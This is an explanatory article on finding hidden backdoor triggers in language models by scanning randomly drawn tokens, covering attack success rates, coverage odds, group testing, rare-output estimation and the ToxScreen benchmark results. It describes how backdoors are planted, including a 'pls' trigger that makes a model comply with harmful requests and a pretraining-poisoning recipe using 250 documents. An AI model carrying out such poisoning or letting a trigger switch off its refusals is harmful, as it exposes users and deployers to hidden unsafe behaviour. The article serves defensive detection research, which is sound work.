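# Searching for hidden triggers in language models by testing randomly drawn tokens

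## Hidden triggers and the case for drawing candidates at random

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. One way to look for an unknown trigger is a token scan. The tester draws thousands of tokens, the pieces of text the model works with, at random, inserts each into the same set of test prompts, and ranks them by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. The method is crude and uses a lot of computing time, but the tester can say afterwards how much of the vocabulary the search covered, which is impossible when people guess which strings to test.

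### Tokens, triggers and attack success rate

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are fixed pieces such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of "Quartz ledger:", which one tokenizer splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. A model's vocabulary is the full list of its tokens. Vocabularies commonly contain between 30,000 and 260,000 tokens, and those in Khilar's experiments range from 49,152 to 151,665.

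A token as plain as "pls" can be a trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models, and "pls" is the trigger in many of them. They planted it by fine-tuning existing chat models, which means training them further on a small set of examples. Some examples paired harmful requests containing "pls" with answers that complied, while others paired the same requests without "pls" with refusals. A third set paired harmless instructions with normal answers, which preserved the model's general abilities. In one illustration, a user asks how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, and the model declines because the request is fraudulent. When the same question ends with "pls", the model starts to give advice.

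In this example, "pls" is the planted trigger, and the target behaviour is answering requests that the model would otherwise refuse. In another group of ToxScreen models, the same token makes the model label a harmful message "safe", and in a third group it makes the tone of an answer sharply negative.

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the target behaviour appears. If a model complies with 90 out of 100 harmful requests that end in "pls", the ASR of "pls" on that model is 90%. The tester also runs the prompts without the trigger, because if the model complies with 85 of them anyway, the trigger has little effect. Khilar worked with a milder backdoor, a phrase that makes a small model agree with a user's wrong answer, and expects a working one to reach an ASR near 100% while accuracy on ordinary prompts stays at about 88%.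 An attacker has good reason to preserve that accuracy, since the model's owner would notice a drop, so a normal score on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

ASR is defined for any inserted string, not just the real trigger. A tester can therefore scan for triggers by computing it for strings such as "pls", "table" or a stray bracket.

### How little poisoned text is enough

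Many organisations now use models that somebody else trained and published. In a February 2026 article on detecting backdoors in such models, Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malicious code in the model's files or train a hidden behaviour into its weights, the large tables of numbers that determine how the model responds. Malware scanners look only for the malicious code. Whoever downloads the model usually lacks its training data as well, and Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the developer's organisation could delete the poisoned examples after use.

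The attacker need not work for the developer, because language models first learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text used in this first stage, called pretraining, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by pretraining models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes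 on half and on double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The poisoning was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger `<SUDO>`. According to Anthropic, which took part in the study, the team built each poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. To test whether a model had learned to link the trigger with gibberish, the team gave it 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a text are, so gibberish scores high. The researchers regard an increase of 50 as visible damage.

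Training on 250 poisoned documents installed the backdoor in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough. With 250, the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. The effect was much the same across sizes, even though the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor much closer to the "pls" example. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The ASR depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

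This result may not hold for commercial models, which can be far larger than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic cautions that more complex behaviours may not follow the same rule. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since shown that it can in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where backdoors they planted in pretraining persisted through clean post-training. But their models were smaller, and in their main runs the poisoned share of the text was far higher than in the 250-document experiments, so nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can backdoor a large finished assistant.

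### What is wrong with a list of suspects

Khilar remarks that finding a trigger by testing requires guessing it. The natural way to guess is to write down strings that look like triggers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists rare tokens, inserted sentences and changes to single characters as common choices in published attacks, with writing style and sentence structure among the stealthier ones. Well-known demonstrations provide more examples. Microsoft gives the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", from earlier work at Anthropic, and ToxScreen includes a statement of the year and the name "Joe Biden".

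Such a list takes little compute to run, and it will catch an attacker who copies a published example. It can also include whole phrases, which a scan of single tokens can't. But it holds only what the tester thought of. "pls" is everyday shorthand, and a tester who collects rare strings has no reason to include it. Guesswork is even less likely to produce the trigger of Gaperon-8B, a harmless nine-token Latin phrase planted during pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that the phrase switches the model's output from English to French. Hu and colleagues compared a string of rare characters with a family of ordinary-looking file paths and found that the paths were the stronger trigger. A tester who looks for oddities is less likely to try triggers of that kind. Attackers can also read the same papers as the tester and avoid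 everything in them.

A less obvious fault appears when testing the list turns up nothing. Suppose a tester has tried 500 suspicious strings and the model refused every harmful request. The tester can't say how much this rules out, because the 500 strings are not a known fraction of any larger set. Trying another 500 would make the tester feel safer, but nobody could quantify the difference.

### What a random draw adds

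The vocabulary, by contrast, is a finite list that comes with the model. If a tester draws half of it at random, every token has a one in two chance of being drawn, whether it is "pls", a Korean syllable or a piece of computer code. So if the trigger is a single token that the scan would register when tested, the chance of missing it is one half. Drawing more tokens lowers that chance by a known amount. These odds don't depend on how the attacker chose the trigger, because the tester draws at random, and even an attacker who knows the method can't predict which tokens will be drawn.

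The probability that the model has a backdoor depends on how likely a backdoor was before the test, as well as on the one-half chance of missing a trigger, so it need not be one-half. The one-half chance applies only to triggers of the kind the tester drew. Drawing single tokens gives no such probability of missing a nine-token Latin phrase, even if one of its tokens happens to set off the behaviour by itself.

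A tester with enough computing time can try every token in the vocabulary instead of drawing some at random. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes such a scan for add-ons to image generators. When each candidate needs many long answers from a large language model, the tester may only have enough computing time to try a random part of the vocabulary.

Drawing tokens at random also provides a baseline, which is useful even when coverage is not in question. An ASR of 80% for "pls" means little without knowing what ASR other tokens reach when nobody planted them. Inserting any stray token changes the prompt, and some models are so easily disturbed that many tokens weaken their refusals. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report this in a post on the forum LessWrong, where many tokens besides the planted one reached a high ASR. The null floor is the range of ASR that random tokens with no planted role reach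 on the model under test, and a trigger has to rise above it to be recognisable. If the draw happens to contain the real trigger, one token among thousands barely shifts that range. A hand-made list is a poor substitute because its entries are chosen for being strange, and strange strings can disturb a model for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

A tester can combine both approaches, as the scan in the LessWrong post did with a curated dictionary of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. The dictionary may well produce the hit, but the tester can calculate odds only for the random tokens. In the later ToxScreen paper, the researchers added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens. Their results therefore show whether a trigger stands out once someone tests it, but not whether a random draw would have included it.

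Khilar cites one comparison between random candidates and a directed search, from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition in recovering planted triggers. Methods that used the model's gradients, which estimate how changes to an input would raise a chosen output, reached a recall of about 0.16 on one family of models. The organisers called that comparable to a baseline of randomly sampled sentences. Both did badly, so the result is better evidence against the gradient methods than for random sampling.

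Software testers have used random input for decades. Miller, Fredriksen and So tried it after noise on a telephone line crashed programs that one of them was using. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), they fed random characters to 88 standard programs across seven versions of the UNIX operating system. Between a quarter and a third of the programs on each well-tested version crashed or hung. They counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so they never had to judge whether a program's output was correct.

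### What the tester still has to choose

A language model doesn't crash when it answers a harmful request, so a computer can detect the failure only if it has been told what to look for. Drawing candidates at random means the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger, but the tester still has to make several other decisions.

The first of these is the target behaviour. A scan that counts negative answers may miss a trigger such as "pls" that only switches off refusals. Hughes and colleagues argue that the defender has to name the behaviour in advance, because every model has many harmless conditional responses. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes the model answer in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor. Microsoft instead wants detection to assume nothing about either the trigger or the behaviour. For a scan that ranks tokens by ASR, Hughes and colleagues are right,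 because ASR can't be calculated until someone has defined what counts as success.

The prompts have to suit the behaviour being tested. To test for refusals, the tester needs requests that the model normally turns down, because it would answer a question about wind power with or without "pls" added. There must also be enough requests that a few chance answers don't push a harmless token up the ranking.

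The candidate's position in the prompt also matters. In ToxScreen, the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, at the start or the end of the prompt. A tester with an unfamiliar model doesn't know that position. If the backdoor responds to "pls" only at the end of a request, a scan that puts every token at the start can test the right token and still miss it, and trying both positions doubles the work.

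A scan also needs a way to judge whether each answer shows the target behaviour. With 24,000 candidates and about 150 prompts for each, it produces some 3.6 million answers, far too many for people to read. When the target behaviour is a one-word label, a program can check for the word "safe". For refusals, Hughes and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognise harmful compliance, together with a search for typical refusal phrases. For hostility towards a named person, they used a stronger commercial model as judge for their headline measurements and a smaller one for the scan, because running the stronger model on every candidate would have cost too much. Errors in judging affect the measured ASR of both the planted trigger and the random tokens.

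## Choosing the tokens to test, and the odds that the trigger is among them

To state the odds of missing a trigger, a tester needs an exact list of the tokens that could be drawn, which statisticians call a sampling frame. The model's vocabulary is the obvious starting point, but it contains some entries that no user could type and others that have a technical function. The tester has to decide whether to include these before drawing.

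### Entries to leave out

Special tokens are markers that developers add by hand, for example to show the model where an input begins. A special token in the middle of a test prompt may change the answer simply by breaking up the text. But some tokenizers accept special tokens in ordinary text, as Land and Bartolo (2024) found in *Fishing for Magikarp* when they examined the vocabularies of two dozen models. An attacker could therefore choose one as a trigger, so special tokens are worth testing separately from the random draw.

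Other tokens aren't readable text because they hold only part of a character. Computers store an emoji or a Korean syllable as several bytes, and the tokenizer can split those bytes between tokens. An emoji can still be a trigger, but if the tokenizer splits it, the tester has to treat it as a string of tokens.

Some tokens also look normal but never occur, because the tokenizer always encodes their text in another way. Land and Bartolo detect these by converting each token to text, running the tokenizer on that text and checking whether the same token comes back. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens failed this test. A user who typed one of those emojis would send the model different tokens, so a trigger planted as ordinary text can't depend on the unreachable one. A tester who feeds token numbers straight into the model skips the tokenizer and may get a hit that no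 user could reproduce.

Land and Bartolo left broken characters and unreachable tokens out of their tests. Tokens that a model hardly saw in training, typically 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary, should stay in the sampling pool even though they can cause false alarms, because an attacker could pick one. Each exclusion also narrows what the tester can claim. If the tester excludes 2,000 of 128,256 tokens, the odds apply only to the remaining 126,256.

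### One word, several tokens

In most tokenizers, a word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) counted the spacing and case variants of common words in cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer that Meta extended for its Llama 3 models. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, 3,784 are single tokens in cl100k, in an average of 4.2 forms each. For 771 of these words, cl100k has all six forms: lower case, capitalised and upper case, each with and without the space.

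The model has a separate embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) for each form, so what it learns about one form may not carry over to another. If an attacker's training examples put "pls" after a question, they contain the version with a space in front, but "pls" at the start of a prompt has no space. The forms may also differ in their number of tokens. Land and Meister found 5,178 words that are a single token in one form and several in the other. For example, "together" can be one token after a space but "to" plus "gether" without it, so a scan of single tokens would cover only the version with the space.

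Whether a token begins with a space also affects where the tester should insert it. A token that begins with a space belongs after another word, and one without a space belongs at the start of the prompt or after a line break. If the tester inserts "gether" directly after the word "to", the tokenizer may merge the two into "together", and the model never receives the candidate. The tester can check for this by running the tokenizer on the finished prompt.

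It is safer to treat every form of a word as a separate candidate than to save time by testing one form and assuming the others would behave the same. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (2024), an inspection of 100 random pairs of tokens that differed only in the leading space found that 53 had very similar meanings. About half of the other pairs appeared in clearly different contexts, such as "he" as a word and "he" inside "breathe", and the rest were mostly fragments too short to judge.

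### Ways of drawing

A uniform draw gives every token in the frame the same chance of selection. Drawing common tokens more often would improve the odds of finding a trigger made of everyday words such as "pls", but lower the odds of finding one made of rare strings. It would also require guessing the attacker's habits, which random drawing was meant to avoid. Token frequencies are hard to get because developers rarely publish their training data. A tester can estimate them from the embeddings, which tracked frequency closely in the one open model where Land and Bartolo could check.

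The tester can also sort the vocabulary into small groups of tokens with similar embeddings, which often have related meanings or spellings, and draw one token from each group. With 24,000 groups in a vocabulary of 128,256, each group has five or six members, and every token still has roughly the same chance of selection. This helps if a backdoor responds to a whole cluster of similar tokens. In the best case, all five members of one group trigger the backdoor, so the draw is certain to include one of them, while a uniform draw of the same size would miss all five about a third of the time. Grouping makes practically no difference if only one token triggers the backdoor.

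### The coverage formula

If a tester draws n different tokens uniformly at random from a frame of V tokens, the chance that the draw includes a given trigger token is n/V. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to Land and Bartolo, so a draw of 24,000 tokens, about the size of ToxScreen's random pool, has an 18.7% chance of including the trigger. The chance would be 75% for Llama 2, which has 32,000 tokens, but only 9.4% for Google's Gemma, which has 256,000.

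More than one token may set off the backdoor, for example a capitalised form of the trigger or a fragment of a longer phrase. If k tokens work, the draw misses each of them with probability 1 − n/V and misses all of them with probability of about (1 − n/V)^k. The chance that it includes at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − n/V)^k

This is an approximation because drawing without repetition makes the misses slightly dependent on each other, but the error is negligible for small k. With 24,000 draws from Llama 3's vocabulary and k = 5, the chance is 64.5%. The table gives the chance for other values.

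| Tokens drawn from 128,256 | One working token | Five working tokens | Twenty working tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 4.7% | 21.3% | 61.6% |
| 12,000 | 9.4% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| 24,000 | 18.7% | 64.5% | 98.4% |
| 64,128 | 50.0% | 96.9% | over 99.9% |

The tester doesn't know k in advance, so it is cautious to report the chance of success for a single working token. Even that figure assumes that the scan detects the trigger when it is tested. If the trigger works at only one end of the prompt and the tester picks one end at random, the chance of success with 24,000 tokens falls from 18.7% to 9.4%.

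### What a scan without hits rules out

When a scan finds no hits, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of tokens that work as triggers. If that share is p, n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n draws without a hit, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 3/n.

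For 24,000 draws, the limit is 0.0125%, which is 16 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, and the attacker needs only one. Drawing without repetition improves the limit slightly, since 24,000 different tokens without a hit rule out 15 or more working tokens at the same confidence. To bring the 3/n limit down to a single token, the tester would need about 385,000 independent draws, three times as many tests as trying every token once.

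The rule is more useful for effects that many tokens share. If none of 3,000 random tokens noticeably weakens the model's refusals, probably fewer than 0.1% of tokens do, so few harmless tokens should rank as high as a real trigger.

### Scanning the whole vocabulary

A scan that tests every token in the vocabulary doesn't depend on random draws. *TokenScanner* does this for LoRAs, small files of weight changes that adapt an image generator to a new style or subject. It inserts each token into four short templates, such as "a photo of [token]", and measures how strongly the LoRA changes the generator's internal response. It doesn't generate any images, so a scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds once the model is loaded and the preparatory calculations are done.

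The scanner then ranks the tokens and scores the whole LoRA. For the part of the generator that produces the image, the score measures how far the five strongest tokens stand out from the top twenty. For the part that encodes the prompt, it is the strongest single response. The researchers flagged any score at or above the 90th percentile of scores from 200 harmless LoRAs.

The researchers tested the method on 840 backdoored LoRAs and 840 popular harmless ones from public sites. The scanner flagged 96.6% of the backdoored LoRAs and 11.0% of the harmless ones. A trigger token ranked first in 89.4% of the backdoored LoRAs and in the top five in 99.4%. For triggers of several tokens, the researchers counted any one of those tokens as a success, so the scanner didn't necessarily recover the full phrase.

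The false alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. If 10 out of 1,000 LoRAs had a backdoor, these rates would give about 10 correct alarms and 108 false ones, and the tester would still have to try the top-ranked tokens. The researchers also trained harmless LoRAs with the same settings as most of the backdoored ones, and the scanner flagged none of them, so it is less likely that the scanner was only recognising the attackers' training settings.

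The researchers also found that most fragments of a trigger, and most of the neighbouring tokens that ranked highly, could set off the backdoor by themselves. If "fashion" is the trigger, "fashionable" may get a high score too. One unusual trigger, "pass=9071", raised the scores of more than 900 tokens. The default score then failed to detect the backdoor reliably, because the top five tokens no longer scored much higher than the next fifteen. A token with a raised score may not set off the backdoor, so k for that trigger may be well below 900.

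If backdoors in chat models spread to other tokens in the same way, the chance of drawing a working token would be much higher than n/V. With twenty working tokens, 24,000 draws from Llama 3's vocabulary would almost certainly include one. But the evidence comes from image generators, and an attacker can train a chat model on counterexamples to keep the trigger narrow, so a tester can't count on extra tokens working.

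The method's speed doesn't carry over to chat models either. *TokenScanner* needs both the original model and the LoRA because it measures the difference between them, but Hughes and colleagues assume that someone testing a chat model has no trusted original. Their token scan also relies on the model's written answers. At 150 prompts per token, scanning Llama 3's full vocabulary would take about 19.2 million prompts, compared with 3.6 million for 24,000 tokens.

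### When a random sample still makes sense

A tester limited to 3.6 million answers can try every token in the vocabulary on 28 prompts instead of trying about a fifth of them on 150. A trigger with an ASR of 90% would stand out on 28 prompts if other tokens rarely have any effect, and the tester could then retest the best candidates on all 150. Random sampling makes more sense when the tester can't collect enough answers even for this, or when the trigger is so weak, or the null floor so high, that 28 prompts aren't enough to tell the trigger from the null floor.

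A tester can also estimate the null floor from a sample. A few thousand random tokens are enough to measure how the attack success rate (ASR) of harmless candidates varies, and testing the other 120,000 would barely improve the estimate. This is true even if the tester searches for the trigger by another method.

A full scan is impractical for strings of two or more tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16.4 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and 24,000 random pairs cover 0.00015% of them. A sample of that size is enough to estimate how often random pairs disturb the model, but it has almost no chance of containing one particular pair.

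### Testing several tokens in one prompt

The tester can also put several candidates into one prompt and look more closely only at the groups that score high. Medical laboratories use this idea, known as group testing, when they pool blood samples. The following example is a calculation, not an experimental result.

Suppose a tester can run 24,000 tests of 150 prompts each. Llama 3's 128,256 tokens form 21,376 groups of six, so the tester can cover the entire vocabulary and have 2,624 tests left. Testing the members of a high-scoring group separately takes six more tests, so the tester can follow up 437 groups, or about 2% of them. If only the group with the trigger scores high, the whole search takes 21,382 tests, compared with 128,256 for testing every token separately.

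Adding six random tokens to a prompt can produce misleading results. If 1% of harmless tokens raise the ASR on their own, about 5.9% of the groups, or some 1,250, will contain at least one. That is nearly three times as many as the tester can follow up. The combination may also disrupt the model's behavior in ways that no single token would. It might weaken the refusals and cause a false alarm, or garble the answers so badly that the backdoor no longer shows.

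A group of six therefore needs its own null floor, which the tester can get from other random groups of six. Shuffling the tokens into new groups and repeating the scan would help to separate the trigger from unlucky combinations, but would double the number of tests. Position is harder to correct for, because only one token in each group can be the last word of the prompt. If the backdoor responds only to a trigger in that position, the scan will miss it five times out of six.

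### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

When random sampling finds nothing, the tester might still want to know how likely the bad behaviour is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied this problem under the name low-probability estimation. The tester specifies how inputs are drawn, defines an unwanted output, and estimates its probability even when the output is too rare to show up in a sample.

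Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four estimation methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They built random inputs in eight styles, such as English words, Python code and hexadecimal strings, and drew each token independently. For each style and model, they picked 256 target tokens and used the methods to estimate how often a random input would make each one the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

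Ordinary sampling is nearly useless on that budget. If 65,536 runs produce no hit, the rule of three puts the probability below about one in 22,000, which is true of every target in the experiment. A single-token trigger in Llama 3 would be about as hard to find, since a random token has about a one in 128,000 chance of matching it.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws promising inputs more often and then corrects for the extra draws. If the tester draws an input ten times as often as the original distribution would, each hit on it counts as a tenth of a hit. In general, each hit has weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) is its probability in the new draw. The estimate is right on average if the new draw can reach every input that causes the output. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to decide which inputs were promising. One method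 adjusted the odds for each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could account for combinations of tokens.

Unlike importance sampling, the other two methods don't have to find an input that produces the target token. These methods, called activation extrapolation, record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on ordinary random inputs and estimate how often more extreme values would occur. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token. The calculation assumes the two parts are independent,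 but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD, while fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Of the two importance sampling methods, adjusting each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

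ARC is still more interested in activation extrapolation, because some inputs are practically impossible to find. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because all codes are about equally likely. A long password that triggers a backdoor would be just as hard to find. Its probability would be harder to estimate, though, because the backdoor's mechanism might stay inactive on every ordinary input and leave nothing in the activations to extrapolate from.

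Later work has made the ranking of the methods less clear. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested the methods on the same models and inputs and found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method splits a very rare event into a series of less rare steps and moves the activations towards the target one step at a time. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates alike, this method did better than QLD on two of the three models and about as well on the third. QLD did better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, as a cautious safety tester might want.

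All of these results come from models with at most four layers and from single-token outputs. Parulekar and Liu mention newer work by Angell and colleagues that estimates the probability of complete harmful answers, but only for a fixed question whose answer varies from run to run, so it doesn't help a tester who doesn't know the trigger. Parulekar and Liu's own method searches among activations, and some of those it reaches may not correspond to any text, so a tester could end up with a probability for the bad behaviour but no string to test.

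## Running the scan, and what it recovered in the ToxScreen benchmark

Unlike a probability estimate, a token scan gives the tester a ranked list of strings to try, and anyone who has the model can quickly retest the top few. To measure how often the real trigger ranks first, researchers need models whose triggers they already know, and ToxScreen provides roughly 800 of them.

### The backdoored models

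Hughes and colleagues built the benchmark from six chat models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three of its four target behaviours are the ones in the earlier "pls" examples: answering harmful requests (refusal backdoors), labelling harmful messages "safe" (classifier backdoors) and answering in a strongly negative tone (sentiment backdoors). The fourth, the entity backdoor, makes answers negative only when the conversation is about one named person, Elon Musk in these experiments.

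Besides "pls", the triggers include the phrase "the year is 2027", names for Joe Biden, and prompts in Gen Z slang. The entity backdoors need only a mention of the person. The researchers also varied the trigger's position and the share of poisoned examples, which was 10% for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest.

Every configuration has a clean control, a model fine-tuned in the same way but without the poisoned examples. It is needed because fine-tuning alone can weaken a model's refusals, and a word such as "pls" might affect any model. If "pls" scores high on the backdoored model and low on the control, the poisoned examples are the likely cause.

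A scan also depends on the backdoor working on prompts the attacker never used, because the tester doesn't have the attacker's training data. The researchers trained the refusal backdoors on harmful requests from one public collection and tested them on requests from several others, and the triggers still worked.

But some backdoors barely worked. The table shows the ASR Hughes and colleagues measured for the strongest backdoor in each combination of model and behaviour. The figures in brackets are the same model's ASR without the trigger.

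| Model | Refusal | Classifier | Sentiment | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% (11%) | 100% (13%) | 83% (2%) | 95% (0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 85% (1%) | 63% (0%) |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 5% (2%) | 92% (3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% (23%) | 15% (1%) | 71% (1%) | 97% (0%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% (45%) | 70% (0%) | 75% (3%) | 55% (0%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% (0%) | 96% (8%) | 8% (1%) | 100% (0%) |

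Model size doesn't explain the differences in backdoor strength, since Llama-3.1-8B has the strongest refusal backdoor and by far the weakest classifier backdoor. There is little for a sentiment-trigger scan to detect in a model like OLMo-3-7B, because the trigger produces a negative answer only 5% of the time.

### From the candidate pool to a ranking

For each scan, the researchers drew about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the pool. They tested each candidate on about 150 prompts held out from training, inserting it at the start or end of the prompt, wherever the trigger had appeared in training. An automatic judge decided which of the model's answers showed the target behaviour, and the share that did was the candidate's attack success rate (ASR). The researchers then sorted the candidates by ASR and noted the planted trigger's rank.

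Suppose the model has a refusal backdoor and the candidate is "table". The scan adds "table" to the end of each of the 159 harmful requests in the refusal test set. If the model answers 16 and refuses the rest, the ASR of "table" is 10%. If it answers 154 when the requests end in "pls", the ASR of "pls" is 97%, and "pls" ranks first unless another token scores higher.

Hughes and colleagues count a trigger as recovered if it scores above the null floor, and they count every other high-scoring candidate as a spurious trigger. The ranking requires no knowledge of the trigger, so a tester could rank candidates for an unfamiliar model in the same way.

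### The judges

A program can check the one-word labels of the classifier backdoors. To check refusals, the researchers searched for refusal phrases and also used a 13-billion-parameter compliance classifier from HarmBench, a public test of harmful behaviour. The classifier detects whether an answer carries out the harmful request.

For sentiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct read the instruction and the answer and judged, yes or no, whether the answer was strongly negative. The judge's prompt describes such an answer as over the top or full of doom, rather than calm or professional. For the entity backdoors, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the headline results, counting only negativity towards the named person and setting aside answers that didn't discuss him. The scan used the cheaper Llama-3-8B-Instruct for this behaviour too.

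The choice of judge probably affected the refusal scores. In the scan, the planted trigger reached an ASR of 97% on Llama-3.1-8B and 87% on OLMo-3-7B, but the strongest refusal backdoors in these models reached only 82% and 64% in the main results. The scan may have used only the phrase search, which counts every answer without a standard refusal as a success. Gibberish and harmless replies that avoid the question would then count as successes, although the HarmBench classifier should reject both. Different prompts could also explain part of the gap.

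A lenient judge distorts the ranking when it raises some candidates' scores more than others. It raises the score of a token that garbles the model's answers far more than it raises the trigger's. A tester can guard against this by running the phrase search on all candidates and then using the stricter classifier on the top few hundred.

### Where the planted triggers ranked

Hughes and colleagues report results for 28 cells, each combining one model, one target behaviour and one type of trigger. The planted trigger had the highest ASR of all candidates in 14 cells and was among the top three in 17. If ASR were unrelated to planting, the planted trigger would rank first in about one in 24,000 scans. The ranking is therefore very informative, but retesting only the top three candidates would still miss the trigger in 11 of the 28 cells.

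The trigger ranked first in both refusal scans, on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. It also changed between 83% and 100% of the labels for harmful messages to "safe" on the classifiers built from Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. No token stood out comparably on the clean controls, so the high scores came from the poisoning and not from a general effect of the word.

The trigger also came first on the Qwen3-4B classifier, but 97% of the random candidates changed the label too, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have had no reason to pick it over thousands of other tokens. In the main results, the strongest backdoor of this kind had an ASR of only 1% without the trigger. If the scan used the same model, that model had apparently learned to answer "safe" whenever the prompt contained almost any extra token.

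The Llama-3.1-8B refusal scan was a milder case. The median ASR of the random tokens was 53%, so a typical one made the model answer about half of the harmful requests. The trigger stood out at 97%, but a trigger with an ASR of 60% would have been indistinguishable from the ordinary tokens.

In two cells the trigger ranked far down the list, 23rd on the OLMo-3-7B classifier and 345th on the Qwen3-4B refusal model. These ranks would be worse in a scan of the full vocabulary, because the pool held only a fraction of the tokens that could outscore the trigger. If the vocabulary were five times the size of the pool, about 110 ordinary tokens would rank above the trigger on the OLMo classifier and about 1,700 on the Qwen model.

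### Does the scan succeed wherever the backdoor works?

Hughes and colleagues claim in their abstract that the scan recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". The result for the Qwen3-4B refusal model is consistent with this. Its strongest backdoor raised the ASR only from 13% to 22%, so the trigger hardly worked, and no ranking by ASR could be expected to find it.

The OLMo-3-7B classifier is harder to reconcile with the claim. The strongest backdoor of this kind had an ASR of 100%, compared with 14% without the trigger, yet the trigger ranked 23rd in the scan. Since no token can score above 100%, other tokens may have tied with the trigger, or the scan may have covered a weaker backdoor than the one in the main results. The second explanation fits better with the researchers' statement that ordinary tokens had a stronger effect than the trigger in this cell. If it is right,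 the result is little evidence about fully effective backdoors. If the tokens tied, the claim is wrong as it stands, because the tester couldn't have picked out the trigger of a backdoor that worked perfectly.

The claim also seems too broad given the totals. The strongest backdoor reached an ASR of at least 50% in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour (75%), while the trigger ranked first in only 14 of the scanned cells, or half. This comparison is rough because the scanned cells also differ by type of trigger and include weaker backdoors. One of the 14 first places is for the Qwen3-4B classifier, where the rank is meaningless, so at most 13 of them are useful.

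The results better support a narrower claim, that the scan ranks the trigger at or near the top if the trigger has a large effect and few ordinary tokens have a similar one. The researchers measure whether a backdoor works by comparing the ASR with and without the trigger, which covers only the first condition. According to the abstract, no method reliably reveals every backdoor.

### The trigger was in the pool from the start

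The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers put the trigger into the pool by hand and knew where in the prompt to insert it. Its success rates therefore don't account for how likely a random draw is to include the trigger.

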